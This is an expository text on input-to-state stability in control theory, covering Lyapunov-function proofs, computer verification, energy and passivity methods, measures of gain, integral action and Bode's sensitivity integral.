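The two forms are equivalent as tests for ISS, but they can give different numbers. For the cubic system, the dissipation form requires us to split the product xd into a term in x and a term in d. One way is xd ≤ x²/2 + d²/2, which leads to

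dV/dt ≤ −x²/2 − x⁴ + d²/2,

and in the long run to x²/2 + x⁴ ≤ D²/2. Another is xd ≤ x⁴/4 + (3/4)·|d|^(4/3), a case of Young's inequality, which leads to x² + (3/4)x⁴ ≤ (3/4)·D^(4/3). The lasting error comes to:

| | D = 0.01 | D = 10 | D = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual error under a constant disturbance | 0.010 | 2.00 | 9.97 |
| Implication form with factor two | 0.020 | 2.59 | 12.57 |
| Dissipation form, first split | 0.010 | 2.61 | 26.59 |
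| Dissipation form, Young's inequality | 0.040 | 2.01 | 9.97 |

The first split gives a nearly exact bound for weak disturbances, but for strong ones the bound grows like the square root of D, while the actual error grows like the cube root. Young's inequality gives a bound that is nearly exact for strong disturbances but four times too high at D = 0.01. All three proofs are correct and use the same V, so it helps to know roughly how large the disturbance will be before choosing an inequality.

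### ISS holds exactly when such a V exists

Sontag and Wang proved in 1995 that a system is ISS if and only if it has an ISS-Lyapunov function.

That V implies ISS is the easier half. Sontag follows the value v(t) of V along a trajectory. At each moment, either α(v) ≤ 2σ(D) or dv/dt ≤ −α(v)/2. In the latter case v falls at least as fast as the solution of dy/dt = −α(y)/2 that starts from y(0) = v(0). This solution fades to zero, and it is a KL function of its starting value and time. Hence

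v(t) ≤ max{ y(t), α⁻¹(2σ(D)) },

and α₁ and α₂ turn this into a bound on |x|. The bound also keeps the state inside a bounded set. A solution can only stop existing by leaving every such set, so this one exists for all time, and an escape to infinity like the one in dx/dt = −x + (x² + 1)·d is impossible.

To prove the converse, Sontag starts from the margin of stability ρ that every ISS system has and writes the disturbance as d = ρ(|x|)·w, where w is any signal of size at most 1. The resulting system is globally asymptotically stable with the same β for every w. A 1996 theorem by Lin, Sontag and Wang then gives a smooth V that falls along every trajectory, for every w. So V falls whenever |d| ≤ ρ(|x|), which is the implication form with χ = ρ⁻¹.

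The proof of the 1996 theorem constructs V from the system's trajectories. Roughly, V(x) measures how far the state could still travel from x under the worst disturbance w. So every ISS system has a suitable V, but the theorem gives no formula for V that you could evaluate without knowing the solutions.

### How the procedure goes wrong

If V rises at some state even with d = 0, the system may be unstable, or V may be the wrong function to use. For example, the system dx/dt = −x + 10y, dy/dt = −y is stable, because y decays on its own and x then follows. Yet V = x² + y² rises wherever x = y ≠ 0. Giving y more weight, as in V = x² + 100y², makes V decrease everywhere except at the origin, which proves stability.

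A more deceptive failure occurs when V does not grow at infinity. Take V = x²/(1 + x²), which never reaches 1, and the system

dx/dt = ½(1 + x²)·(−x + √(1 + x²)·d).

A short calculation gives dV/dt ≤ −V + |d| for every x and d, which has the form of a dissipation inequality. But when d is constant at 2, a state that starts at the target reaches infinity after about 1.4 time units. The proof fails at step 4 because V is always below 1, so the trapping set V ≤ 2 is the whole line and doesn't bound the state.

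The decrease can also saturate. For Sontag's example dx/dt = −arctan(x) + d, the candidate V = x·arctan(x) does grow at infinity, and

dV/dt ≤ −arctan(x)² + (π/2)·|d|.

The first term never gets below −π²/4, so no level set traps the state when |d| ≥ π/2. Some level set does when |d| < π/2, so this V gives the system's exact disturbance limit for small-disturbance ISS. If the decrease tends to zero far from the target instead of levelling off at a positive value, we can conclude only integral ISS. Angeli, Sontag and Wang proved that a system is integral ISS exactly when some V satisfies the dissipation inequality with an α that need only be continuous, zero at zero and positive elsewhere.

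A saturating decay term can, however, suggest a limit that the system doesn't have. The marble with a = 1 has no ceiling on the disturbance, but V = ln(1 + x²) gives dV/dt ≤ −2x²/(1 + x²) + |d|, which suggests a ceiling of 2. In the implication form, the same V falls whenever |x| is greater than |d|, however large d is, so it is worth trying that form before settling for a weaker guarantee.

Finally, a valid proof can give a useless number. Suppose that dx/dt = −x + d and dy/dt = −y, so that only x feels the disturbance and the lasting error is at most D. With V = x² + y²/10,000 we get

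dV/dt ≤ −2√V·(√V − |d|),

so the state ends up where V ≤ D². This set is an ellipse that extends to 100D in the y direction, and the proven gain is 100. If we carry out steps 3 to 5 purely in terms of distances, V is only certain to fall beyond about 50D, and the gain becomes roughly 5,000. With V = x² + y² it is 1. The warning sign is a level set much longer in one direction than in another. It also helps to simulate a few constant disturbances, since the largest error they leave is a lower limit on the true gain.

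### Finding V by computer

When both f and the candidate are polynomials, each inequality in the procedure requires some polynomial to be nonnegative everywhere. This is hard to check in general. However, *Computation of Lyapunov Functions under State Constraints using Semidefinite Programming Hierarchies* (2020) explains that checking whether a polynomial is a sum of squares is a semidefinite program, a convex problem over matrices for which efficient solvers exist. A sum of squares can't be negative, so finding one proves the inequality. For the cubic system and V = x²/2,

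−x²/2 − x⁴ + d²/2 − dV/dt = ½(x − d)²,

which proves the first dissipation inequality above in a single line.

To find such an identity, software writes the polynomial as zᵀQz, where z is a vector of monomials such as 1, x, d and x², and looks for a matrix Q with no negative eigenvalues. The unknown coefficients of V enter linearly, so the same program can also search for V. *SOSTOOLS Version 4.00 Sum of Squares Optimization Toolbox for MATLAB* (2013) documents one of the free toolboxes that automate this. Q grows quickly with the size of the system. For a polynomial of degree 6, it has 286 rows when the states and disturbances total 10, and 1,771 when they total 20.

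On a bounded region, an exponentially stable polynomial system always has a sum-of-squares Lyapunov function. *A Converse Sum of Squares Lyapunov Result with a Degree Bound* (2012) proves this and bounds the degree that the function needs. Over the whole state space, a stable polynomial system may have no polynomial Lyapunov function. Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo gave the example dx/dt = −x + xy, dy/dt = −y in 2011. From x = 1 and y = 20, x climbs to almost 9 million as y falls to about 1, and then x returns to zero. A Lyapunov function V must decrease along this path, so it must be larger at the start than at the peak. But the peak grows exponentially with the starting value of y, too fast for any polynomial V to meet this condition. The function ln(1 + x²) + y² works, but a search over polynomials cannot find it because it is not a polynomial. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov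 Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026) cites a newer two-dimensional example in which every term of the dynamics has the same degree.

Neural networks can represent many more shapes of V. But training only makes the inequalities hold at sampled states, so a separate program has to check the states in between. In *Stability of Jordan Recurrent Neural Network Estimator* (2025), this program is an SMT solver, which decides whether a set of inequalities has a solution. The solver searches for a state that violates the ISS-Lyapunov conditions. Any state it finds goes into the training data, and training and checking repeat until the solver proves that no violation exists within a stated radius.

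SMT solvers become slow as systems grow. A faster alternative is α,β-CROWN, a verifier for neural networks that Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, apply to control. It computes a guaranteed lower bound for a function on a box of states. If the bound isn't good enough to settle the question, it splits the box and tries again, with tens of thousands of boxes in parallel on a graphics processor. For a system in discrete time with disturbance w, Li and colleagues check that

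V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) + ψ(w)

for all states with V ≤ ρ and all disturbances with ψ(w) ≤ ν. This is the dissipation form in discrete time. If ν/κ ≤ ρ, the state never leaves the region.

This kind of verification covers only a bounded region, and it usually leaves out a small neighbourhood of the target, where both sides of the inequality approach zero and numerical bounds can't separate them. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) uses a solver to verify a Lyapunov function for the three-state Lorenz system on a cube of side 2, excluding a ball of radius 0.1 at its centre. Such a check can't by itself show that the error vanishes with the disturbance, but a separate analysis of the linearized system can often cover the excluded neighbourhood.

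In *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026) trained controllers together with a Lyapunov function V that bounds the effect of disturbances and modelling errors. They certified regions up to 78 times larger than those certified by an older method that replaces each nonlinearity with quadratic bounds.

For large systems, it helps to give each part its own V. Zhou, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Neural Vector Lyapunov-Razumikhin Certificates for Delayed Interconnected Systems*, did this for simulated vehicle platoons, drone formations and microgrids with up to 50 agents, in which each agent learns its neighbours' states with a delay of up to five time steps. For agent i the condition is

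Vᵢ(next state) ≤ Σⱼ γᵢⱼ·Vⱼ(xⱼ) + ψ·|dᵢ|,

where the sum runs over the agent and its neighbours and the weights γᵢⱼ add up to at most 1 − ε. In the long run every Vᵢ is then at most ψD/ε, however many agents there are. To cope with the delays, they require the inequality only when no recent V in the neighbourhood exceeds a fixed multiple of the agent's own.

They check these conditions on a grid, with a margin large enough to cover any change between neighbouring grid points. Agents with the same dynamics and connections share one V, so one check is enough for all of them. Verification took about six minutes for both 10 and 50 vehicles, and at most 34 minutes for the other systems. Without sharing V, verification took over 75 minutes for 10 vehicles and exceeded the five-hour limit for 50.

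The result is narrower than ISS because Zhou and colleagues verify only a bounded set of disturbances and, far from the target, only the histories that the system can reach from a chosen set of starting conditions. The margin also depends on an upper limit on how sharply each agent's dynamics can change. They derive this limit from an analytic model, although the method is meant for agents whose dynamics are not known exactly. A certificate also does not imply a small error. In the drone simulations, the certified controller had a tracking error of 34.57, compared with 34.58 for the uncertified controller that it imitates.

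## Proving it for systems with friction, from their energy

For a machine, the first V to try is its energy. Friction removes energy, and a disturbance can add energy only by doing work, so the formula for dV/dt is usually short.

Take a mass of 1 on a spring with friction, pushed by a force d:

q'' + q' + q = d.

Here q is the displacement and v = q' is the velocity. The energy is E = v²/2 + q²/2, where the first term is kinetic and the second is stored in the spring. Differentiating gives

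dE/dt = −v² + vd.

Friction removes energy at the rate v², and the disturbance supplies it at the rate vd, force times velocity.

### Passivity

Since v² is never negative, the spring's energy never rises faster than the disturbance supplies it. Control theorists call a system with this property *passive*. The general definition involves an output y, some quantity that depends on the state and has as many components as d. *An Integrated Design of Optimization and Physical Dynamics for Energy Efficient Buildings* (2017) states it as follows: the system is passive if there is a function S(x) ≥ 0, called a *storage function*, such that for every start and every input

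S(x(t)) − S(x(0)) ≤ ∫₀ᵗ y(s)·d(s) ds.

*Introduction to Passivity-based Control* (2026) explains that you can't extract more energy from a passive system than it held at the start. The storage function need not be physical energy. Whether a system is passive also depends on which output you choose. For example, the spring is passive from force to velocity but not from force to position.

Much of the interest in passivity comes from feedback loops, since joining two passive systems in negative feedback gives another passive system. Passivity also gives a recipe for designing a single controller, which *Passivity-Based Nonlinear Control* (2026) describes in two parts. *Energy shaping* makes the target the minimum of the storage function, and *damping injection* feeds back the output with a minus sign, so the stored energy drains. A proportional-derivative (PD) controller does both. Its proportional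 part acts like a spring attached to the target, and its derivative part acts like friction.

### Why the energy is not enough

At a turning point the spring is at rest, so friction removes no energy, even though the position error is at its largest. Without a disturbance the spring still converges, because it can stay at rest only at q = 0. This argument, which goes back to LaSalle, proves asymptotic stability but gives no rate of decrease to compare with a disturbance.

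The energy is also not an ISS-Lyapunov function, because a disturbance can make it rise no matter how far the state is from the target. If d is a constant push and the mass is moving at v = d/2, then dE/dt = d²/4, which is positive for every q.

### Adding a cross term

The repair is to add a multiple of qv to the energy:

V = v²/2 + q²/2 + qv/2.

The derivative of qv/2 is (v² + q·q'')/2, and q'' contains −q. The new term therefore contributes −q²/2, a decrease that depends on position. It also contributes +v²/2, but friction already supplies −v². Adding everything up gives

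dV/dt = −V + (v + q/2)d

exactly. At a turning point this is −q²/2 + qd/2, so V now falls there whenever |q| is greater than |d|.

To get a bound, complete the square:

V = (v + q/2)²/2 + 3q²/8.

It follows that |v + q/2| ≤ √(2V) and |q| ≤ √(8V/3). If the disturbance never exceeds D, the first of these gives dV/dt ≤ −V + D·√(2V). Dividing by 2√V turns this into

d(√V)/dt ≤ −√V/2 + D/√2,

which is the marble's inequality with a = 1/2. Hence √V(t) ≤ exp(−t/2)·√V(0) + √2·D, and

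|q(t)| ≤ exp(−t/2)·√(8V(0)/3) + (4/√3)·D.

Since 4/√3 is about 2.31, the lasting position error is at most about 2.31 times the peak disturbance. The same limit holds for the velocity, because V is symmetric in q and v. The proof gives the right speed of recovery, since the undisturbed spring does decay like exp(−t/2). The error bound is looser, since a constant push of size D leaves an error of D, and the worst possible disturbance with peak D leaves about 1.39D, as the next section shows.

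The factor 1/2 in the cross term can be replaced by any ε between 0 and 0.8, and V = E + εqv will still be positive away from the target and decrease when d = 0. Above 0.8, V increases at some states because friction no longer offsets the growth of the cross term there.

For a spring with friction coefficient c, q'' + cq' + q = d, the factor c/2 plays the same role as long as c is below 2. The lasting error is then at most

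2D / (c·√(1 − c²/4)).

For c = 0.1, this bound is about 20D. No valid bound can be below 10D, because a sine-wave disturbance of peak D at the spring's natural frequency sustains an oscillation of amplitude 10D.

### Passive systems that are not ISS

If we remove the friction altogether, the equation becomes q'' + q = d and the energy satisfies dE/dt = vd. The spring is still passive. But if it starts at rest and d = cos(t), which is a disturbance at its natural frequency, then

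q(t) = (t/2)·sin(t).

After 200 time units the swings reach about 100, and they keep growing. A weaker disturbance only takes longer to produce swings of that size, so the undamped spring is not even small-disturbance ISS.

Friction need not act directly on every variable, but its effect has to reach all of them through the dynamics. Suppose two masses are on separate springs and only the first has friction. Without a disturbance, the total energy never rises, but the second mass can oscillate forever. If a third spring joins the masses, the second can't keep moving without moving the first, so the friction drains energy from both.

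A spring can also have plenty of friction and too weak a pull. Consider

q'' + q' + q/√(1 + q²) = d,

where the restoring force never reaches 1. The energy is now v²/2 + √(1 + q²) − 1. It grows without bound in every direction and again satisfies dE/dt = −v² + vd, so the system is passive. It is also globally asymptotically stable when nothing disturbs it. But with d = 2, a net force of about 1 remains far from the target. The velocity approaches 1, where friction balances that force, and the mass drifts away for ever.

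A cross term still gives something here. Write s for the restoring force q/√(1 + q²), add sv/2 to the energy, and let W = v²/2 + s²/2 + sv/2. Then

dV/dt ≤ −W + √(2W)·|d|,

so V falls whenever W is greater than 2d². Because |s| never reaches 1, this guarantees a decrease outside a bounded region only if |d| is below √3/4, about 0.43. The system is therefore small-disturbance ISS at least up to that ceiling. The true ceiling can't be higher than 1, since a constant push of 1 already has no balance point.

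Friction can saturate as well. In q'' + q'/√(1 + q'²) + q = d, the friction force stays below 1. A disturbance of size 1.1 that always pushes in the direction of motion adds energy faster than friction removes it, so the swings grow without limit. For ISS, the restoring force and the friction must therefore have the right sign and also be able to exceed a disturbance of any size.

### Angeli's theorem and robot arms

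In 1999 David Angeli found a way to prove ISS from the energy without constructing a cross term. His *Input-to-state stability of PD-controlled robotic systems* assumes a dissipation inequality in which only an output y has to appear:

dV/dt ≤ −α(|y|) + σ(|d|).

It also assumes that the system is *input-output-to-state stable* (IOSS), which means that

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ₁(‖d‖∞) + γ₂(‖y‖∞).

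Someone who observes only d and y could then conclude from their sizes how large the state can be in the long run. Angeli proved that the two assumptions together imply ISS.

With velocity as the output, the damped spring satisfies both conditions. Its energy obeys dE/dt ≤ −v²/2 + d²/2, and it is IOSS because it is ISS. The undamped spring lacks the dissipation but is still IOSS. Without friction, the function V with the cross term satisfies dV/dt = −V + (v + q/2)(v + d), so a small velocity and a small disturbance imply a small position error in the long run. The spring with the saturating force has the same energy inequality as the damped spring, but it isn't IOSS. If it starts from rest with d = 2, its velocity never exceeds 2 while its position grows without bound.

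Angeli applied the theorem to robot arms under PD control, with an outside torque d at the joints. Here V is the kinetic energy plus the energy of the controller's artificial springs. An arm's inertia changes as it moves, which creates centrifugal and Coriolis forces, but these cancel out of dV/dt. As for the spring, dV/dt is then the power supplied by the disturbance minus the power lost through the derivative action.

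The earlier example of an arm with a sliding hand, which is not ISS under PD control, differs in that its inertia has no upper limit. C2E2, a software tool for verifying such systems, includes among its examples a version of this arm whose inertia is 1 + r² when the hand is at distance r. The centrifugal force on the hand is r times the square of the turning speed. At a turning speed of 1, this force cancels the part of the controller's pull that grows with r, however far out the hand is.

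For arms whose joints all rotate, the inertia is bounded, and Nunes, Hsu and Lizarralde (2008), in *Arbitrarily small damping allows global output feedback tracking*, construct the ISS-Lyapunov function explicitly. Their controller measures only the joint angles and estimates the velocities with a filter. If q̃ is the position error, q̇ the velocity and M the inertia matrix, their cross term is

ε·q̃ᵀM q̇ / √(1 + |q̃|²).

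Because M varies with position, the derivative would contain terms of size |q̃|·|q̇|² without the square root, and far from the target these would exceed any friction. The square root bounds them by a constant times |q̇|², so the friction dominates when ε is small enough.

The proof requires viscous friction in the joints, but any positive amount is enough. It doesn't require gravity compensation, because the gravitational torque on such an arm is bounded and can be treated as part of the disturbance. Nunes and colleagues obtain an α that behaves like r² near the target and a σ that behaves like r, so for weak disturbances their bound on the lasting error shrinks only like √D, while the actual error shrinks in proportion to D. The bound also gets worse as the friction decreases, because ε has to shrink with it.

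This kind of proof is harder without natural friction. *Observer-less Output Feedback Global Tracking Control of Lossless Lagrangian Systems* (2013) presents a controller that makes frictionless machines follow a moving command using only position measurements. The controller achieves uniform global asymptotic stability, but this implies only local ISS, and the paper lists a global proof with a strict Lyapunov function as an open problem.

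Many industrial arms use a PID controller, which adds a term for the accumulated error. Chaillet, Loría and Kelly, in *Robustness of PID controlled manipulators with respect to external disturbances*, also construct a strict Lyapunov function for this case. They allow discontinuous disturbances such as dry friction, but they prove semi-global practical stability instead of ISS.

### When the energy gives only integral ISS

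IOSS can fail even if, in the ideal case, the output is enough to tell whether the system is at its target. A weaker condition, *zero-detectability*, requires only that the state converge to the target when there is no disturbance and y stays exactly zero. According to Dashkovskiy and colleagues, a system is integral ISS exactly when some output satisfies both zero-detectability and Angeli's dissipation inequality, where α may be any continuous function that is zero at zero and positive elsewhere.

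The spring with the saturating force meets these requirements. If its velocity stays zero, its restoring force must be zero, so it is at the target. It is therefore integral ISS, and we can see why from its energy, which changes at the rate −v² + vd. This rate is at most d²/4, so the disturbance can raise the energy by at most a quarter of ∫d² in total. When d stays at 2, this limit keeps rising, which is consistent with the drift.

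In 2010, Bayu Jayawardhana, Eugene Ryan and Andrew Teel showed how to compute an integral ISS gain for a class of dissipative systems directly from the function that describes the energy supply. The state then converges whenever the disturbance's total energy, measured by this gain, is finite.

### Port-Hamiltonian systems

Many recent results use *port-Hamiltonian* models, which describe a system by its total energy H and by how energy flows between its parts and through its connections to the outside. The simplest case is one in which losses affect all of the stored energy. *Port-Hamiltonian Control and Structure-Preserving Algorithm for Grid-Forming SVGs* (2026), which deals with devices that support the voltage in power grids, even defines ISS by the inequality

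dH/dt ≤ −αH + β|d|², with constants α and β > 0.

This inequality implies that H is eventually at most (β/α)·D², with no cross term needed. It is generally a stricter condition than ISS. The damped spring, for example, is ISS but fails the inequality with H = E, because its velocity is zero at the turning points and friction removes no energy there.

A flexible beam has infinitely many state variables, but damping may act on it at only a single point. *Input-to-state stability of second-order port-Hamiltonian systems under nonlinear dynamic boundary feedback* (Elghazi, Jacob and Prieur, 2026) studies a beam clamped at one end, with a spring-and-damper controller at its free tip. It extends a result for first-order models from *Stabilization of port-Hamiltonian systems by nonlinear boundary control* (2018).

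Their conditions are quantitative versions of the ones the springs illustrate. The motion at the ends of the beam must be bounded by what the controller measures and applies at the tip. When the beam itself loses no energy, this implies that the tip's motion over a long enough time shows how much energy the whole beam holds. The energy P in the controller's spring must grow at least quadratically, P(q) ≥ c|q|² for some positive c, which rules out a saturating force. The controller's friction force R must satisfy v·R(v) ≥ c|v|², which rules out saturating friction. A spring that stiffens as it stretches, with P(q) = q²/2 + q⁴/4, is allowed.

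Elghazi and colleagues call their result ISS, but they measure the disturbance by the square root of ∫|d|² instead of its peak. Like an integral ISS bound, theirs therefore becomes useless under a disturbance that never stops. Their proof contains a stronger statement, however. For some fixed time T and some factor b < 1, it shows that with a disturbance at the tip

energy at time T ≤ b·(energy at time 0) + C·∫₀ᵀ |d(s)|² ds.

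If we apply this to each period in turn and replace |d| by its peak D, the lasting energy at the end of each period is at most C·T·D²/(1 − b). So the beam has the same kind of peak bound as the damped spring.

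## Measuring how tightly a system holds its target

For the damped spring q'' + q' + q = d, the Lyapunov function shows that the lasting position error is at most 2.31 times the peak disturbance. Because the spring is linear, we can also calculate the error exactly. The result depends on which disturbances we allow, and engineers use "gain" for at least three different results.

### Three gains for a linear system

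Under a constant disturbance d, the spring comes to rest with q'' = q' = 0, so q = d. Its *steady gain*, the lasting error per unit of constant disturbance, is 1.

If d is a sine wave of frequency ω, in radians per unit of time, q settles into a sine wave of the same frequency. To find its amplitude, replace each time derivative by s, which turns the equation into (s² + s + 1)q = d. The ratio G(s) = 1/(s² + s + 1) is the *transfer function*. A disturbance of amplitude 1 produces an error of amplitude

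|G(iω)| = 1/√((1 − ω²)² + ω²).

The gain is largest at ω = 1/√2, where it equals 2/√3, or about 1.155. Engineers call this maximum over all frequencies the *peak gain* or H-infinity norm. It also limits energy, so if the spring starts at rest, ∫q² is at most 1.155² times ∫d².

However, the peak gain doesn't bound the error under every disturbance of size at most D, which is what ISS requires. For that we need the *impulse response* h(t), the motion after a sharp kick that gives the resting mass a velocity of 1:

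h(t) = (2/√3)·exp(−t/2)·sin(√3·t/2).

Any disturbance is a stream of small kicks, so once the start has faded,

q(t) = ∫₀^∞ h(s)·d(t − s) ds.

The integral is largest if d always has size D and its sign at time t − s matches the sign of h(s). The *worst-case gain* is therefore ∫|h|. For the spring, h changes sign every 3.63 time units. The first half-swing contributes 1.163 to the integral and each later one contributes 0.163 times as much as the one before, so the total is 1.163/(1 − 0.163), or about 1.39. A push of constant size that reverses direction every 3.63 time units achieves this gain. Starting from rest, three reversals are enough to reach a gain of 1.389.

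Here are the three gains for the spring q'' + cq' + q = d with different amounts of friction, and for the marble dx/dt = −x + d:

| | Steady | Peak | Worst-case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marble, a = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Spring, c = 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Spring, c = 1 | 1 | 1.155 | 1.39 |
| Spring, c = 0.1 | 1 | 10.0 | 12.7 |

The gains are equal when the impulse response never changes sign. If it does change sign, a well-timed disturbance can amplify the motion it has already caused, and more so with less friction. The steady gain is the same in every row, so you couldn't distinguish these systems by testing them with constant pushes.

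For a general linear system dx/dt = Ax + Bd, Sontag gives the ISS gain ‖B‖·∫‖exp(sA)‖ ds. For the spring with c = 1, this formula gives 2.84, which is a valid upper bound on the gain but not its actual value. The bound is about twice the worst-case gain for the position because it also covers the velocity, and because it replaces each matrix by its norm before integrating, which ignores the direction in which the disturbance pushes.

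### Tracing a gain curve by experiment

In a nonlinear system, doubling the disturbance doesn't always double the error, so we need a curve rather than a single number to describe the gain. For each D, the curve gives the largest distance from the target that persists in the long run, over every starting state and every disturbance of size at most D. For the earlier system dx/dt = −x − x³ + d, the curve is nearly proportional to D when D is small and grows like the cube root of D when D is large.

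If you have the machine but not its equation, you can measure the curve of error against peak disturbance by experiment. For a chosen peak D, you apply constant pushes in each direction, sine waves over a range of frequencies, and square waves with different switching times. Square waves are the most important to test thoroughly, because in a linear system the worst disturbance is always at one of its limits. You repeat each test from several starting distances, discard the data from before the runs agree, and record the largest distance from the target after that. The largest value over all runs gives one point on the curve. Repeating the process for other values of D, spaced by equal factors, gives the other points. On logarithmic axes, a slope of 1 means error is proportional to disturbance, and a slope of 1/3 means it grows like the cube root of the disturbance.

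Each point is only a lower bound on the true curve, since an untried disturbance or starting point might take the system farther from the target. With c = 0.1, testing only constant pushes would give the spring a gain of 1, when its worst-case gain is 12.7. Similarly, a system whose pull weakens with distance can stay close to the target from nearby starts but diverge from distant ones. You also can't safely extend the curve past the largest D you tried, since a system that tolerates every disturbance below some ceiling may diverge above it.

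To get an upper bound from data, you have to assume something about the dynamics. *Data-driven input-to-state stabilization* (2024) assumes that the dynamics are polynomials built from a known list of terms and that the noise during the experiment stayed below a known limit. Each measurement then rules out some values of the unknown coefficients. The method uses the remaining values to design a controller that makes the system input-to-state stable.

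For the marble, suppose that dx/dt = −ax + d, where a is unknown and |d| was at most 0.2 during the experiment. If we measure dx/dt = −3.9 at x = 2, then a lies between 1.85 and 2.05, and the gain 1/a is at most about 0.54. If the pull could be any function of x, we could not use this measurement to bound the pull at x = 3.

### Removing constant disturbances altogether

A stronger pull reduces the error under a constant disturbance but never removes it. *Integral action* does. The controller keeps a running total z of the error and pushes back in proportion to it:

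dx/dt = −ax − z + d, dz/dt = kx.

The total stops changing only when x = 0, and x then stays at zero only if z = d. So if the system settles, it settles exactly on the target, and the controller cancels the disturbance without measuring it. The steady gain is therefore zero for any positive a and k.

Integral control removes constant errors only if the resulting system is stable. An integral controller of strength k added to the damped spring removes them when k is below 1, but makes the oscillations grow when k is above 1. *Lecture Notes on Control System Theory and Design* (2020) adds the condition that the uncontrolled system must not block constant inputs. An integral controller cannot correct a variable if a steady push has no lasting effect on that variable.

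A system with a steady gain of zero can still be sensitive to disturbances. With a = k = 1, the equations for z and x are those of the damped spring, with z as the position and x as the velocity. The peak gain from d to x is 1, the same as without the controller, but the worst-case gain rises from 1 to 1.31. A slower controller raises the worst-case gain further. If k is very small and d stays at D for a long time, z climbs to D. If d then switches to −D, the controller and the disturbance push in the same direction, and the marble travels almost to −2D before z catches up.

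Bacteria seem to use integral action. *Escherichia coli* reacts when the concentration of a nutrient changes, then returns to its usual behaviour even if the new concentration persists. In 1986 measurements described by Sontag, Segall, Block and Berg recorded a population's average response to a brief pulse of attractant. A transfer function with a steady gain of zero fits the data. Integrating the fitted pulse response also reproduces the response they measured to a lasting change in concentration. In one model of the chemistry, the combined concentration of bound and unbound receptors changes at a rate proportional to the error, so it serves as the running total of the error.

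### What it takes to reject other signals

Integral action cannot fully cancel a disturbance that keeps growing. If d = rt, then z has to grow at rate r to keep up, which requires a constant error of r/k. Adding a second running total, of z, would remove this error. The *internal model principle* is the general rule that a system can reject every disturbance of some persistent kind only if it contains a part that can generate such disturbances by itself. An integrator with no input holds a constant value, so it can generate any constant disturbance. Rejecting a sine wave of frequency ω requires an oscillator of the same frequency.

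Sontag, in *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model*, gives a short proof for linear systems. Let p(s)/r(s) be the transfer function from the disturbance to the error y, in lowest terms. Suppose that the disturbances are the solutions of a linear differential equation with polynomial m(s), for example m(s) = s² + ω² for sine waves, and that none of them fades by itself. The error can fade for all of them only if p contains m as a factor, because nothing else could cancel the undamped oscillation. Now divide r by p, which gives r = αp + β for some polynomials α and β. The equation ry = pd becomes

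αy = d − (β/p)y.

So the system has a feedback part, β/p, whose only input is the error. Since p contains m, this part can keep producing the disturbance when the error is zero. For the marble with integral action, p = s and r = s² + as + k = (s + a)s + k, so β/p is the integrator k/s.

For a numerical case, give the marble with a = 1 an oscillating controller:

dx/dt = −x − z + d, z'' + z = dx/dt.

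With the controller, a disturbance of frequency 1 leaves no lasting error, whatever its amplitude and phase. At frequency 1.1, the controller reduces the gain from 0.67 to 0.23, but at frequency 2 it raises the gain from 0.45 to 0.60. The steady gain is still 1, because the oscillator can't generate a constant.

The principle needs a condition to exclude trivial cases, such as a system whose output is always zero, which rejects every disturbance without containing a model of any. Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham, who proved the best-known version in the 1970s, required the regulation to keep working after arbitrary small changes in the system under control. Sontag instead requires the output to react to sudden changes in the disturbance, which suits bacteria because they need to detect a change before they adapt to it. *Robust Regulation of MIMO systems* (2017) proves a necessary and sufficient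 condition for systems with several inputs and outputs. The condition is necessary if the system must also follow moving commands, but may be too strong if it only has to reject disturbances.

In the theorem, a "model" is a part that can reproduce the signal, and it can be as simple as a tank that fills and drains. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) notes that an abstract version of the theorem assumes the controller runs by itself once the system is inside the target set. A controller that must keep responding to noise to stay there doesn't satisfy this assumption.

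Engineers can use the principle to decide what to find out about a disturbance. Brändle and Allgöwer (2025), in *IMMPC*, combine an internal model with a controller that plans ahead and keeps inputs and states within limits, and test it on a system of four connected tanks. Their method requires knowledge of the equation that generates the disturbance, but not of the disturbance itself.

### Suppression at some frequencies costs amplification at others

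The oscillating controller made the marble more sensitive to disturbances at frequency 2, and better tuning wouldn't have avoided this kind of side effect. The *loop gain* L(s) is the factor by which the feedback loop multiplies a signal on one trip around it, leaving out the minus sign of negative feedback. The *sensitivity* S = 1/(1 + L) is the ratio of a disturbance's effect with feedback to its effect without feedback. Feedback reduces the effect of disturbances at frequencies where |S| is below 1 and increases it where |S| is above 1.

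Hendrik Bode found that

∫₀^∞ ln|S(iω)| dω = 0.

The logarithm of S averages to zero over all frequencies if the system is linear with constant coefficients, the closed loop is stable, L is a ratio of polynomials whose denominator has degree at least two higher than its numerator, and the system without feedback has no exponentially growing modes. Halving the effect of disturbances over a band of frequencies of width 1 must then be offset by, for example, doubling it over another band of the same width or increasing it by 7% over a band ten times as wide. Engineers call this the waterbed effect.

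For the marble with integral action and a = k = 1, L = 1/(s(s + 1)), which meets Bode's conditions. The controller reduces the effect of disturbances with frequencies below 0.71 and amplifies the effect of faster ones. The reduction is about tenfold at frequency 0.1, and the worst amplification, by a factor of 1.47, occurs near frequency 1.17. This controller is therefore an excellent choice if the disturbances are slow.

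The condition on L is easy to overlook. Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019), in *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints*, work out the example

S(s) = s²/(s² + s + 1),

which is the damped spring again, viewed as a free mass that feedback holds in place. Here L = (s + 1)/s² falls off only like 1/s at high frequencies, and the integral is −π/2 instead of zero. More suppression than amplification is therefore possible. Raising the marble's pull from a = 1 to a = 10 even reduces the effect of disturbances at every frequency. Emami-Naeini and de Roover show that, for systems that are stable without feedback, the integral measures how much faster the feedback makes the system. But a pull like this has to act instantly. A controller with a sensor and a motor has some lag, which makes L fall off faster and brings the total back to zero, with the amplification at high frequencies.

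If the system is unstable without feedback, the total is positive. Each mode that grows like exp(pt) adds πp to it, or π times the real part of p if the mode also oscillates. *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (2016) illustrates a related waterbed effect with a stick balanced on a hand. If all the weight is at the top of a stick of length ℓ, then p = √(g/ℓ), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a one-metre stick, p is 3.1 per second. If the hand's corrections have no effect above 10 radians per second, all of the amplification must occur below that frequency, and |S| must reach at least exp(3.1π/10), or about 2.7, somewhere in that range. For a 25-centimetre stick it must reach about 7, which is one reason short sticks are harder to balance.

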